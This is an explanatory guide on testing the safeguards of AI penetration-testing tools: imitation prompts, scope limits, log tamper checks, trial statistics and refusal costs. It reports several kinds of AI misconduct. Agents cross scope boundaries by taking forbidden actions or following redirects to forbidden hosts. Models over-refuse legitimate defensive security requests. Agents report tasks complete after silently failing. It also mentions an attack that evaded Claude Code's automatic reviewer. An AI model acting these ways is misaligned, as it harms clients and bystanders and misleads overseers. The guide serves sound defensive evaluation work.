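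One imitation per session is enough, and more would distort the result. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays followed by feedback helped the students find more of the rare Ts in the other displays. This worked about equally well whether the researchers scattered the extra displays through the task, with a T in every one, or grouped them in the middle, with a T in half. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped with targets similar to their own.

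Airports already use something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how airports project pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags to measure screeners' performance and give them feedback. Frequent imitations may therefore be good training for security testers, but in an acceptance test they would make the warning look more effective than it will be once the imitations stop.

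### Consent and debriefing

Planted tests deceive people at work, and some phishing exercises have caused real trouble by doing so. In August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz sent its staff and students a test email claiming there was a confirmed Ebola case. The university had to assure them the same day that there were no cases (*Phishing email with misleading health information*, 2024). ITPro's *‘They risk damaging confidence’* reports that a Canadian health board apologised after a test that offered hundreds of employees paid leave. The bait caused the trouble in both cases. A testing tool doesn't need such cruel bait, because a prompt with the wrong server name is enough.

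These rules should prevent most of the harm:

- **Ask for general consent.** Operators should know that some prompts over the next few months may be imitations, but not which ones. In the company phishing study *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), researchers gave no notice of the study, to avoid changing behaviour, although staff generally knew that they might receive simulated phishing. Asking for consent may make operators a little more careful, which seems a fair price.
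- **Have someone else review the imitations.** *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a "trusted agents committee" that meets before each phishing exercise.
- **Protect bystanders.** *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) argues that no deception is justified if it would significantly harm them. An operator who believes the imitation may halt a real test or ring the client, so someone on duty has to know about it.
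- **Attach no penalty.** The buyer should store results under random identifiers and keep individual scores from managers.
- **Debrief quickly.** In the ministry experiment described in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, employees learned the next day why and how the researchers had run it, how they had protected privacy, and where to send questions. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* adds that people should be able to withdraw after they learn of the deception.

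The buyer should also mark each imitation in the audit trail after the debriefing. Otherwise an investigator may later mistake an approved attack on a live server for a real one.

### Trying targets outside the scope

The forbidden targets must be servers that the buyer owns, because a tool that fails this test really will attack them. A reasonable set has ten variants of each of these six cases:

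- a server that nobody listed
- an excluded server inside a permitted range
- a permitted page that redirects to a forbidden server
- a permitted name whose address changes during the test
- a permitted target after the agreed dates
- a script that calls the tool's library directly instead of using the normal command

*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes following a redirect or a name lookup to a forbidden host as a common agent failure. It also gives a good borderline case, in which the scope covers every subdomain of example.com except staging.example.com, and the tool encounters internal-staging.example.com. A careful tool would ask a person what to do.

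The buyer should check for traffic at the forbidden server rather than wait for a successful attack. The best evidence for this is *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents 30 security tasks that they could complete only by breaking the stated scope. In one task, the agent had to find a code in a helpdesk ticket, but it could read the ticket only by reassigning the ticket to itself, which the rules forbade.

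Eight models made 1,440 attempts under a scope and crossed the boundary in an estimated 558. The agent submitted the code in only 227 of those, found it but did not submit it in another 46, and tried something forbidden without obtaining the code in the remaining 285. A buyer who counted only successful attacks would have missed 59% of the violations.

Caldwell and colleagues also ran every task without a scope, and buyers should copy this step. Two of the models completed only 12.2% of the tasks even when everything was allowed, so their low rate of obtaining the code under a scope is weak evidence of restraint. Similarly, a request that fails because of a mistyped address can look like a successful block. Before each case, the buyer should lift the limit on an isolated network and confirm that the request arrives.

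The benchmark probably overstates how often agents would stray in ordinary work, where there is usually a permitted way to finish the job. An AI judge also identified the violations that the code check missed, and a human expert who reviewed 50 of the runs it flagged agreed with it on 36. Still, formal rules of engagement worked no better overall than a casual message, which is useful to know when writing a scope. The buyer should therefore test the software's limits separately from the agent's behavior, by keeping the same model and changing only the controls around it.

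### Reading the log without having seen the session

A reviewer who was not present should be able to read the log and explain who tested what, with whose permission, which warnings appeared and what happened. The buyer checks the answers against a second record. Asking another reviewer the same questions without the log also helps, because people can guess a good deal from context. When Dai and colleagues made this comparison with coding agents, three AI readers correctly named the fault an agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, and in 17% or fewer when they had only the finished code.

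A good account doesn't mean the log is complete. When the researchers asked one of those readers directly whether logs were faithful, it doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of the 13 intact ones. The deletion test therefore needs to include intact logs, and the reviewer should not know how many.

The buyer should remove an entry from the middle of one log and the last entry from another. In a third session, the buyer should stop the software from recording one action. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a hash chain protected by a secret key caught all 500 alterations, 100 each of five kinds. These included deleting the middle entry but not deleting the last one, which a chain alone can miss. If the reviewer misses the unrecorded action, the buyer also needs an outside record.

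### How many trials are enough

If a safeguard fails each trial with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance of passing 60 trials in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So a buyer who sees no failures in 60 trials can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, but cannot conclude that it is zero.

If a safeguard goes through n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small. A claim that the failure rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure, and a single failure sharply raises the number of trials needed.

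| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 29 | 46 |
| Fails less than 5% of the time | 59 | 93 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | 473 |

The trials also have to differ from one another. Sending 300 requests to the same forbidden address tests that address thoroughly but provides almost no information about redirects. The 500 alterations in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* are closer to five trials than to 500, because a fixed calculation will usually give the same answer each time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for events before trusting a report that none occurred. A limit test that never checks the forbidden server's own traffic would not count as thorough.

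People are much harder to test in these numbers. If a firm has 12 testers and each refuses one imitation, the true rate of approval could still be 22%. A small firm therefore cannot prove much about its warnings, but a program can test an enforced limit against 300 different forbidden targets overnight. This is a good reason to use enforced limits for the most serious dangers.

### Measuring the costs

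The buyer should time the same jobs with the safeguards on and off, including any wait for approval, and count how many permitted tests of each type the software blocks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending networks in an authorised competition. The models refused or only vaguely answered 12.2% of requests overall, but 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack.

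Mentioning permission did not reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned it and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mention from the first group, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the method is not. Campbell and colleagues also point out that an agent may fail silently after a refusal and report the task as complete, so the buyer should compare what the agent reports with what it did.

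The drawback buyers are most likely to miss is displacement, when operators move to a tool without safeguards. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, some security teams switch to open models on their own machines after a hosted service refuses them. One company quoted there also does its exploit work locally for secrecy, so safeguards don't explain all such moves. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models also slow the response to live incidents.

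A stricter tool can prevent fewer dangerous mistakes overall if it leads operators to use unprotected tools instead. A strict tool that stops 90% of dangerous mistakes but loses 40% of jobs to an unprotected one stops 54% overall, while a milder tool that stops 70% and loses 5% of jobs stops 66.5%. To estimate how many jobs are lost this way, the buyer can compare the test traffic at the network gateway with the tool's log, and survey operators anonymously about what else they use.

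### Two numbers that prove little

A low number of dismissed warnings, which vendors may cite as evidence, is ambiguous. Operators may have become careful, but the number also falls if the software shows fewer warnings, if operators switch them off or if they leave for another tool. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of the rules are so broad that they allow almost anything. Each rule reduces protection as well as the number of prompts that users can dismiss. Even if operators are heeding more warnings, they may be abandoning tests that the client wants.

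Even a ten-gigabyte log of prompts cannot show that anyone had permission to run a test if it doesn't include an operator's name or a reference to the scope. The log may be large because the test ran all night or because the software repeats its settings in every line.

### An invented tool, before and after

Rattle is an imaginary AI red-teaming tool, and all its results here are illustrative. It puts a red badge on 31 of its 40 techniques. At the start of each run, it shows the target's name above a box that the operator ticks to confirm they have permission. It writes its log to a file on the operator's computer.

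The buyer's tests suggest three changes:

1. **Replace the badge** with a separate rating for each risk and a short line naming the worst likely effect.
2. **Replace the ticked box** with a signed scope that the software checks before every connection. A prompt appears only for irreversible or doubtful actions, and the operator has to type the target's name.
3. **Send each log entry to the client's server** as the software writes it, with a running number, the operator's name from the sign-in and the version of the scope.

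The second round needs new cases because the developers may have fixed only the old ones. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's automatic reviewer, it held back one set of attacks until Anthropic had improved the reviewer. The improved version caught about half of the held-back attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, warn that testing becomes "performative" without this sort of check on fixes. Rattle's second round also needs new operators, since the first group now expects imitations.

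| Illustrative result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions from labels (baseline 50%) | 110 of 240 (46%) | 192 of 240 (80%) |
| Imitations refused | 3 of 24 (13%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Ordinary requests refused | 2 of 24 (8%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Out-of-scope cases that reached the target | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Facts that the reviewer got right from the log | 52 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
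| Deleted or unrecorded entries noticed | 2 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Intact logs wrongly flagged | 2 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Permitted tests blocked | 0 of 200 | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Extra time for each job | 1 minute | 14 minutes |
| Jobs done with another tool | 5% | 8% |

The original Rattle fails every test. Operators who see its badge predict damage less accurately than a fixed guess would, because they expect damage from techniques that cause none. They refuse imitation requests hardly more often than ordinary ones, and ticking the box cannot block connections.

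The scope check brings the largest improvement, although 60 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 5%. The new prompt is clearly better than the box, but with only 24 operators the true refusal rate could be between about 35% and 72%. The reviewer noticed all 14 entries that the buyer had deleted from the middle or end of a log, but none of the seven that Rattle never recorded.

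A buyer could reasonably accept the new version for tests of named targets, on two conditions. The client's gateway has to keep its own record, because of those seven entries. Someone also has to be available to correct the scope quickly, since nine blocked tests in 200 will annoy people. The share of jobs done with other tools has already risen. If that share keeps rising, the buyer should find out which checks people are avoiding before adding more.
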